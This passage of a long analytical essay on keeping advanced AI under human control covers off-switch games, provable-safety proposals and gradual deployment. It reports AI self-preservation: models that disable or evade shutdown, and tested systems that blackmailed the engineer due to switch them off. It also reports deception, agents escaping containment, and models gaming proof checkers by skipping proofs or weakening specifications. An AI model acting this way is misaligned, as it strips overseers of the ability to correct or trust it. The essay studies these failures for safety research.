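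The robot defers because the person's decision carries information. If the robot were switched off at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, and it would act instead. The paper's example of a bad judge is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car has good reason to be sure it should drive safely to preschool. The child has little idea what the switch is for, so nobody would want the car to let the child use it.

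The paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is less harsh than assuming a fixed error rate. In its model, the chance that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β at 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, but one worth 50 less than 0.01% of the time. The assumption seems fair for someone choosing between two jobs, but it is doubtful for someone judging a superintelligence's plan for a national power grid, where the stakes are enormous and the person may not be able to follow the plan.

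Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is steeper when it has more options.

### Machines that are confident and wrong

If a robot is rightly 95% confident, overruling a person who errs 10% of the time benefits that person on average, because acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5. But suppose the robot is 95% confident when its actual chance of being right is 60%. It still acts, which is worth 2, when deferring would have been worth 5. People want an off switch mainly for cases like this, where the machine's estimates are wrong and it hasn't detected the error.

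*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. In its game, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person's preference, θ, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the machine is supposed to learn which from the person's instructions. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine calculates 2 + 52θ and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. Ordering it to shut down doesn't help, because it treats the order as more evidence about θ. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of games, and the loss of 50 in each of these averages out to 2.5 across all games. Since the person can never gain more than 2 in a game, no strategy makes the machine worth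 turning on.

Carey then had the machine obey shutdown orders automatically. The person can now ask for the safe action and press the switch if the machine ignores the request, which yields a payoff of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. This fails again if the machine can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works. Rewarding the machine heavily for shutting down leads it to shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what it would lose by shutting down, the machine is indifferent, and any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework, so he was arguing against relying on uncertainty alone.

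*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction. The paper proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five of the usual conditions for corrigibility across all environments where it can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It recommends separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that the agent rules out unsafe actions before it considers its task.

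Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a program without bugs. *The problem of 'fully updated deference'* points to an option that the off-switch game leaves out. The machine could stop people from switching it off, learn what they want by watching them, and then act on what it has learned. In the example above, a machine that could learn the truth without any loss would act only if the action was good, so this plan would be worth 6. That is as good as deferring to a perfect judge and better than deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. A machine that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown now. Russell and his co-authors had already noted that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

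People could accept such a machine if what it learned was right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example where it isn't. A machine assigns zero probability to people wanting anything other than blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It can find out which of the three fits best by asking questions, but it can never conclude that people want none of them, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

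Russell replied in the same article that this is just a machine with a fixed, wrong goal, and that designers should not give any machine such a prior. He thought people would probably still be much better off than on their own if the prior left out their true preferences but included a version that would give them 99.9% of the value. He added that continuing to run and observe is an action, so a machine that doesn't know whether people would allow it should ask, unless the action is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking once it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thought that any learning rule anyone can now write down would settle on something far from human values. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce a machine that did the right thing but did not let people stop it.

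Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement is mainly about whether a machine could form a model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell is right that a good prior removes the danger in the paperclip example. His 99.9% figure doesn't show that a good prior is achievable, because it measures the error by its results. A description of human preferences could omit only the wish to make one's own decisions, and a powerful machine that followed it could give people comfortable lives that they hated.

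Russell himself lists several ways a machine's model of human preferences could be wrong. A machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. Preferences also change over a lifetime, so designers have to decide whether a machine should serve a person's current preferences or the ones they will have in ten years. They also have to work out how to keep the machine from changing what people want to make its job easier. Most decisions also affect people who want different things, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how to handle those conflicts.

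### AssistanceZero

MIRI's more practical complaint was that nobody knew how to build an assistance game into a network trained by gradient descent. Russell answered that future systems might combine such networks with parts that people can program, and mentioned AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Less than three years later, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), again co-written by Russell, extended AlphaZero to play an assistance game.

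The assistant's task is to help a person build a house in a simple version of the video game Minecraft. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than twenty.

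A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. The assistant learned early in training that most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it settled on placing hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action. Their network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one.

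The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. The team recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained a model to imitate them. They added some planning because the model built too slowly by imitation alone. Working alone, this simulated builder took about 245 actions to build 90% of a house. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179 actions and slightly more of the house was finished, about a quarter of it built by the assistant. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% of the house and saved the builder only about four actions.

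Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

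Russell's theory predicts this behaviour, and a trained network showed it in a game far larger than any researchers had tried before. This is still weak evidence about control. The game has no off switch, so the assistant could not gain by resisting one. The researchers tested the assistant on houses it had not seen, but these came from the same collection as the training houses, and it could represent any arrangement of blocks. It therefore never faced a person whose goal it could not represent, the case that worries Yudkowsky.

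Laidlaw and colleagues also only sketch how the method might apply to today's language models. In their sketch, the actions are chat messages, one language model plays a user with a task in mind, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user, because deceiving the user would not fool the judge. But the judge would stand in for the person's preferences, and if its judgments were consistently wrong in some way, training would build that error into the assistant, much as Carey's programmer built in the wrong sign.

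### Russell's position in 2026

Russell's diagnosis has changed since *Human Compatible*. In 2022 he was warning mainly about fixed objectives that people put into machines. By July 2024, in a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he thought language models had made things worse because developers train them to imitate people. People have goals, and a model that imitates them well is likely to acquire goals too. It would pursue these for itself, as when a chatbot tries to persuade a user to marry it. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference in November 2026 that these "imitation humans" had picked up a strong drive to protect themselves. He cited tests in which systems read the email of the engineer who was due to switch them off, found evidence of wrongdoing, and blackmailed him.

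Such tests show that some models will act to avoid shutdown in a staged situation. They don't show that imitation is the reason, since a system that protected itself only to finish its task could do the same. The cause matters for Russell's remedy because, if models absorb these drives in pretraining, adding an assistance game afterwards, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, might leave the drives in place. Russell would rather build systems from parts that engineers understand, and in 2022 he expected the field to move back in that direction within a decade. He still thinks the older methods may prove right. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from late 2026, he compared the enthusiasm for language models to the boom in expert systems in the 1980s.

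Some of his recent remarks sound as if he has given up. In October, after OpenAI dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive, he said it was "about time", as The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports. InternetUA's account of the same interview has him calling perfect alignment an unattainable goal and regretting that he ever used the word. After the Riemann proof he told NDTV that it seems "extraordinarily difficult" to say how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. (He fears that they might also hand it over gradually.)

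These remarks are consistent with his proposal, which never called for machines that know exactly what people want. In the Estonian interview he still recommended machines that are never fully certain of their objective. In the 2024 talk he had also asked how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves, and answered, "Obviously, we can't". He then asked instead what mathematical problem a machine could solve so that people would be guaranteed to be happy with the result, however capable the machine was. The first question assumes a contest between two parties with separate aims, which people would lose to a stronger opponent. A machine whose only aim was to satisfy human preferences would have no reason to compete with people, and greater ability would make it more useful. Russell thinks the assistance game may be the problem he is looking for, and that under certain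 assumptions researchers can prove that people would be happy with the solution. He can therefore believe that a solution exists while expecting the systems now on sale to lead to loss of control. He said in 2024 that assistance games were not ready to replace ChatGPT.

For now, Russell wants developers to give formal guarantees of safety before they release a system. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, Russell compared this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that he asked for a barrier that developers can pass only by showing that their system is safe, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. He told Sinha in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’* that a moratorium could be very short if someone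 developed safe AGI tomorrow.

Russell would start by making developers prove that their systems won't do specific things, such as copy themselves without permission or break into other computers, because "safe" is too vague to prove. Companies reply that nobody can make such promises about a language model. Russell blames the technology they chose, and compares them to an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers and then objected when the regulator asked for proof that the birds wouldn't eat them. But his own design would need a harder proof, that a machine's model of human preferences leaves out nothing important. Nobody can yet state exactly what that would mean, whereas engineers can at least define what it means for a program to copy itself.

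## Tegmark's case for provable safety and no superintelligence until then

Russell wants developers to prove specific things about a system before they release it. Max Tegmark wants this too, and he proposes having AI write the proofs so that people would only have to check them. He also wants nobody to build superintelligence in the meantime.

Tegmark's hopes for AI have changed less than his view of the industry. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017) he described futures in which AI helps people cure diseases and settle other planets, and others in which it rules or replaces them. He called himself a mindful optimist, meaning he expected a good outcome if people planned and worked for one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and in October 2025 the institute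 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In a debate soon afterwards, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he was still enthusiastic about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and about self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save over a million lives a year. He would rather have twenty years of such tools and then a safe superintelligence than rush to build superintelligence within three years.

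### Programs that carry their own proofs

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Suppose a programmer needs a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. The specification says that the result must be at least a, must be at least b, and must equal one of them. The program returns a if a ≥ b, and otherwise returns b. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which meets all three requirements. Otherwise, b is larger and the result is b, which also meets them. The proof covers every possible pair of numbers, whereas a tester could try a million pairs and miss one that fails.

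Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to do this for the most powerful AI. (Steve Omohundro made the 2008 argument that advanced AI would seek resources and self-protection.) Their plan works roughly like this:

1. Developers train a neural network in the usual way, and it learns to do something useful, such as translate or steer a drone.
2. People, with AI's help, write a specification of what the finished program must and must not do.
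3. AI turns what the network has learned into an ordinary program and writes a proof that the program meets the specification.
4. A small checker, which AI has no part in writing, goes through the proof line by line.
5. Computers run the program only if the proof is valid. The network itself never goes into service.

The same rule would apply to machines. Chips would not run unproven code, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Turing's theorem allows this kind of cautious check. A terrorist who wanted AI to design and spread a virus would be blocked at every stage.

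The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With ten symbols, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of fifty symbols. A checker reads only one string and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, provided the checker and the computer it runs on have no faults.

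AI can make the search for a proof easier by breaking the proof into parts. If a proof requires forty yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion combinations to try. Splitting it into two separate halves of twenty choices each leaves only about two million combinations to try.

Turning a network into a program is harder. A model might write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes an equation for how things fall, or a second AI might examine the network and work out its method. Tegmark described a small success in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*. His team took a network that had learned to add, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that networks will be able to export more of their knowledge, as a share of the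 total, as they become more intelligent. But he and Omohundro had acknowledged that a system might need to be at least as capable as AGI to export all of it, and some researchers think that would be too late.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable AGI because, if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated in some way, and a superintelligence might find that way. This is true in principle for an exactly described computer with a finite number of states. But the proof could be far too long for anyone to find, and it would apply only to the description, which the actual machine may not match.

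### How well AI writes verified programs

Tegmark calls writing programs with proofs "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user asks for a program in plain English and hopes that it works. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models more than 2,000 specifications in each of three languages. The models had to write both the program and the proof. They usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

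| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust (with the Verus verifier) | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Tegmark usually quotes the right-hand column. Dafny and Verus fill in much of the proof automatically, while Lean fills in less. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training data contained plenty of mathematics in Lean but little software.

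Models did better when someone else had already written the program and they only had to complete the proof. On 782 Dafny programs, the success rate for a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for the best model about a year later, a very fast rise of 21 percentage points. Several models combined reached 96% in 2025.

Most tasks required a single function, and solutions typically took fewer than 100 lines. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. Its specification required the result to be another such list whose value is the sum of the other two. Of the 62 tasks of this kind, which involve arithmetic on large numbers, 48% were solved by at least one model in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust.

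The team also had to guard against cheating, so its software rejected answers that included a command to skip the proof or replaced the specification with one that any program would meet. Weak specifications were harder to catch. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful answers, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. A specification for the larger of two numbers would be too weak without its last requirement. The checker would then correctly accept a program that returns |a| + |b|, which is always at least a and at least b but usually equals neither.

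These results come from 2025 models, and the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof suggest that writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Researchers are also moving on to larger software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding tasks alongside a set of proofs from an existing codebase, and Tegmark said in November 2025 that his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal. Even with better provers, someone will still have to write the right specification.

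### What a proof about the world would need

A proof about a program doesn't prove what will happen when someone runs it. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

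Dickson thinks Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser would be far harder to prove safe. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects over several years on a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to check that their machine was the one the proof described.

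In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, try to deal with the gap between programs and the world. Their framework has three parts: a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, for example, the specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance each year of dangerously low blood sugar. The world model would describe how bodies respond to insulin, and the verifier would calculate whether the doses keep the risk within the limit.

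People agree on how to measure danger from an insulin pump, but not on how to measure whether a system "does no harm to people". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people dispute whether some cases count. If a chatbot advises someone to leave a secure job, the advice could be harmful or very good, depending on facts about their life that no specification contains. One option in the paper is to write the specification in logic but let a neural network interpret words such as "harm". The proof would then depend on a network whose judgment nobody had proved correct.

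The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that bound is about 90% for a thousand steps but only 14% for twenty thousand. The model can also list everything people might do instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier can require safety in every case.

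Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work, so if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be too. But such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. It might also be too limited for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Finally, they reply that any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of a widely used software-testing tool argues that this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time listing specific dangers and asking how each could happen.

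A commenter on Dickson's article objected that he had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal, since a synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens. That is much more practical, but Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that AI should produce only biological designs that were "provably safe for humans". A proof that covers only known pathogens gives no protection against a new one.

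Software is the easier place to start. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest first proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, which is easy to specify. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded at the UK government-funded research agency ARIA, has also moved towards software. ARIA had planned to pay for specialised AI that could produce safety proofs. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled this part because ordinary models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably learn to do the work anyway. He chose to expand the programme's verification tools, which had been aimed at controlling physical systems, and proposed a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first test. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA plans tools for fleets of AI agents to use. A verified firewall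 would make it harder for a misaligned system to break into a power station, but it would not correct the system's aims.

### Tools and Scientist AI

Another way to keep control is to build systems that lack some of the properties that make AI dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman in one field but does nothing unless someone asks, while a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre thinks people can govern such "Tool AI", however capable it is, as long as no system combines all three properties at or above the level of the best humans. By this standard, agents that work unsupervised for days on many kinds of task are already getting close to combining all three.

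Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would explain the world and answer questions without having goals of its own. It would keep many theories and weight each by its probability given the data, a method that Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally probable given the evidence. Under the first, the drug is harmless, and under the second, it kills one patient in ten. An ordinary neural network might confidently predict that the drug is harmless. A Scientist AI would estimate the risk of death as 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to estimate the chance that another AI's planned action will cause harm, and to block the action if that chance is too high.

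A system with no goals has no reason to resist an off switch, so this design would avoid the persistence that worries MIRI. But people can easily turn a tool into an agent. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes how a user can ask the tool which action would be best, have a robot carry it out, and repeat this in a loop that a programmer can write in a line or two. Limits on the tool's design would therefore need to come with limits on how people use it.

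Limited systems would also have to compete with unlimited ones. Tegmark expects verified programs to keep up because, in his view, neural networks are exceptional at learning, but once they have found a good method, ordinary code can run it as efficiently. If Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than send him up to steer. This works for rockets because engineers can say what a correct flight is. It works much less well for recognising a cat, replying to an angry customer or judging whether a legal argument is persuasive, because nobody can write a specification to prove a program against. Companies most need neural networks for tasks like these. Tools can do very well in areas such as protein folding, but a company that refused to sell general agents would probably lose much of the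 market to one that sold them, unless the law stopped both from doing so.

### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry among the signatories. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

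The statement is less demanding than Tegmark's own position. It doesn't mention proofs, so a scientist who thought thorough testing would be enough could sign it. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. In the institute's poll of Americans, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark's claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to count everyone outside that 5%, so the 64% figure is a better measure of support for the statement.

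### Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued against the prohibition in the debate with Tegmark. He thought no law could define superintelligence without banning things people want. He expects that by about 2030 a system may have solved the main open problems in mathematics, sped up much of science and become a better lawyer and programmer than any person, without posing the danger Tegmark fears.

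Tegmark answered that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to convince independent experts that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to drug approval, where the rules don't have to name every possible side effect. His example was thalidomide, which he said had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The drug actually harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, few of them American because the US regulator had refused to approve it, and this history supports his argument better than his version does.

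Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check things like the metal in a plane's turbine blades, and don't ask for proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark said that regulators care about the overall risk and leave the details to the company. He said that before starting work, the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. But engineers can make that calculation because they know how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable figures for a superintelligence. Until someone does, Tegmark's rule would in practice ban superintelligence, which is what he wants.

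Ball also worried about who would control the regulator. AI affects so many jobs that established businesses and professions would press for rules that shield them from competition, as well as rules that prevent catastrophe. He added that researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe, so governments would end up licensing a single group to do this, which could itself be dangerous. Proofs would only partly remove that danger, since Tegmark's plan still requires someone to train the powerful network that produces the program, although a checker can then reject the program without running it.

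Tegmark and Ball differed most over whether people can learn from mistakes. Ball wants companies to release new technology, courts to punish reckless harm, and governments to turn experience into standards over a decade or more, possibly after superintelligence arrives. In the meantime, he would control physical bottlenecks, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He accepted that lawsuits can't deal with the worst cases, since no company could pay for a pandemic. After OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that models could reason through problems step by step, he also changed his mind and decided that the risks from biology and hacking justified some targeted regulation.

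Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars. He thinks it stops working once a single mistake is too many, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb. The events of 2026 partly support both him and Ball. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did no harm, and a careless definition of superintelligence might have banned the model that found it. The OpenAI agents that got loose over the summer caused harm, but people were able to stop them and study what had gone wrong. Ball's approach works only if people can do the same with each new system, and he gave no way to tell in advance when they will no longer be able to.

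## The case for gradual deployment

The leading laboratories share Ball's hope that people can learn from mistakes as AI improves, and they base their plans on it. None of them claims to know yet how to control a superintelligence, but they think the best way to find out is to work with a series of progressively stronger systems.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic argue

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for gradual deployment in 2023. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so the company expected to learn more from releasing weaker systems than from planning alone. It also wanted to avoid having only one chance to make a powerful system safe. It promised to change its plans if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example by helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race. It thought developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

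Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the argument on AI progress being continuous. The company used to imagine AGI arriving in a single leap, which would make today's systems useful mainly for practice. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe. If a model became too risky to sell widely, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or withhold it and release only the tools and technologies the model had developed.

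Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is more about building strong models than about releasing them. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who don't work with the strongest systems may end up studying the wrong problems. Anthropic admits that this work could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also doesn't assume that safety is achievable. If the problem proves close to unsolvable, the company sees its job as collecting the evidence and raising the alarm. It adds that this situation might look the same as a safe one until very powerful AI exists, so people could not use years of smooth deployment to tell the two apart.

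Both companies make money by releasing models, so this conclusion suits them whether or not it is true. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes how it became "a product company" that learns from how people use its systems. In 2023 OpenAI pointed to a cap on its investors' returns as protection against reckless releases, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that half a dozen sources told Fortune that OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Anthropic, by contrast, trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until publicly available models had nearly caught up. Companies can profit from a sound argument, but their interest is a good reason to check what each part of this one requires.

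### What has to be true for it to work

Real use can reveal failures that tests miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then hold ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day, and somebody will probably complain. This helps only if people notice the failure and the developer can fix it before it does much damage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. Starting with few users limits the damage. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* notes that GPT-3, for example, began as a private beta.

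Ordinary use can't reveal every kind of failure, however. In a September 2025 talk, the researcher Joe Carlsmith used "dangerous input" to mean a situation in which an AI system could try to disempower humanity with a real chance of success. Customers could hold a trillion conversations with today's models without producing one. Developers can't watch a model fail in such a situation, retrain it and try again, so Carlsmith thinks the model's good behaviour has to carry over on the first try from situations where it had no such option.

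Gradual deployment is also supposed to give institutions time to adapt. OpenAI expects people to learn what AI is like by using it, and governments to write rules while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI claims in *Our approach to AI safety* that releasing its tools step by step has drawn people into the discussion more effectively than if they had never used them. That is believable, but institutions also need to finish responding to one step before the next arrives. Laboratories now replace their best models every few months, while a regulator can easily spend a year writing a rule and another year finding out whether it works. Even the developers have trouble keeping up. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it needs to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically".

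Small steps should also keep mistakes correctable, provided each system resembles the last. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that this approach works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, computation would grow roughly fourfold each year, and by a factor of only about 1.4 between models released three months apart. But small increases in computation don't guarantee small changes in behaviour. Anthropic says that large models differ from smaller ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, which is one of its main reasons for studying the strongest models.

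Correcting a mistake also requires being able to withdraw the system. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded.

Finally, each generation of AI is supposed to help make the next one safe. Anthropic observes that a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people supervising a much stronger system would be in the same position. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore want AI to help with the supervision. Models already criticise other models' answers, and the companies hope that later ones will invent better alignment methods. This works only if people can trust these models, or at least check their work, and if the models are as useful for safety research as for making AI more capable. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that using intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven".

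### GPT-2's staged release

The first well-known trial of gradual release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation, so it held back the full model and published four sizes over about nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each version was available to everyone. Staged releases today usually give one finished model to a growing number of users.

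OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits.

OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were planning to misuse GPT-2. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists four research organisations that studied the larger versions before OpenAI released them to the public. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

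In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected GPT-2's better samples. Readers later rated the credibility of the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72 out of 10 and the full model at 6.91. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for causes ranging from white supremacy to jihadism.

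OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it not accurate enough to use alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, it would flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones.

When the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no case of anyone doing it. It acknowledged it could not know about every threat.

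OpenAI could control only its own release schedule. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. Stability AI's staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, went worse. In 2022 the company let people use the model on its own servers before publishing it, but somebody leaked it after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

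People still disagree about the lessons of GPT-2's release. In 2025 OpenAI cited it as a case of "outsized caution" from when the company expected AGI to come in a leap. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research and helped plan the release, said publicly that none of the caution was based on that expectation. As Nolan reports, he said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, just as it now recommends. He worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's updates from 2019 support his account. They don't show whether the delay prevented any harm, since criminals may have found GPT-2 too weak to be worth using.

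*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that, for later releases, a neutral board rather than the developer should choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### Carlsmith's plan to put AI to work on safety

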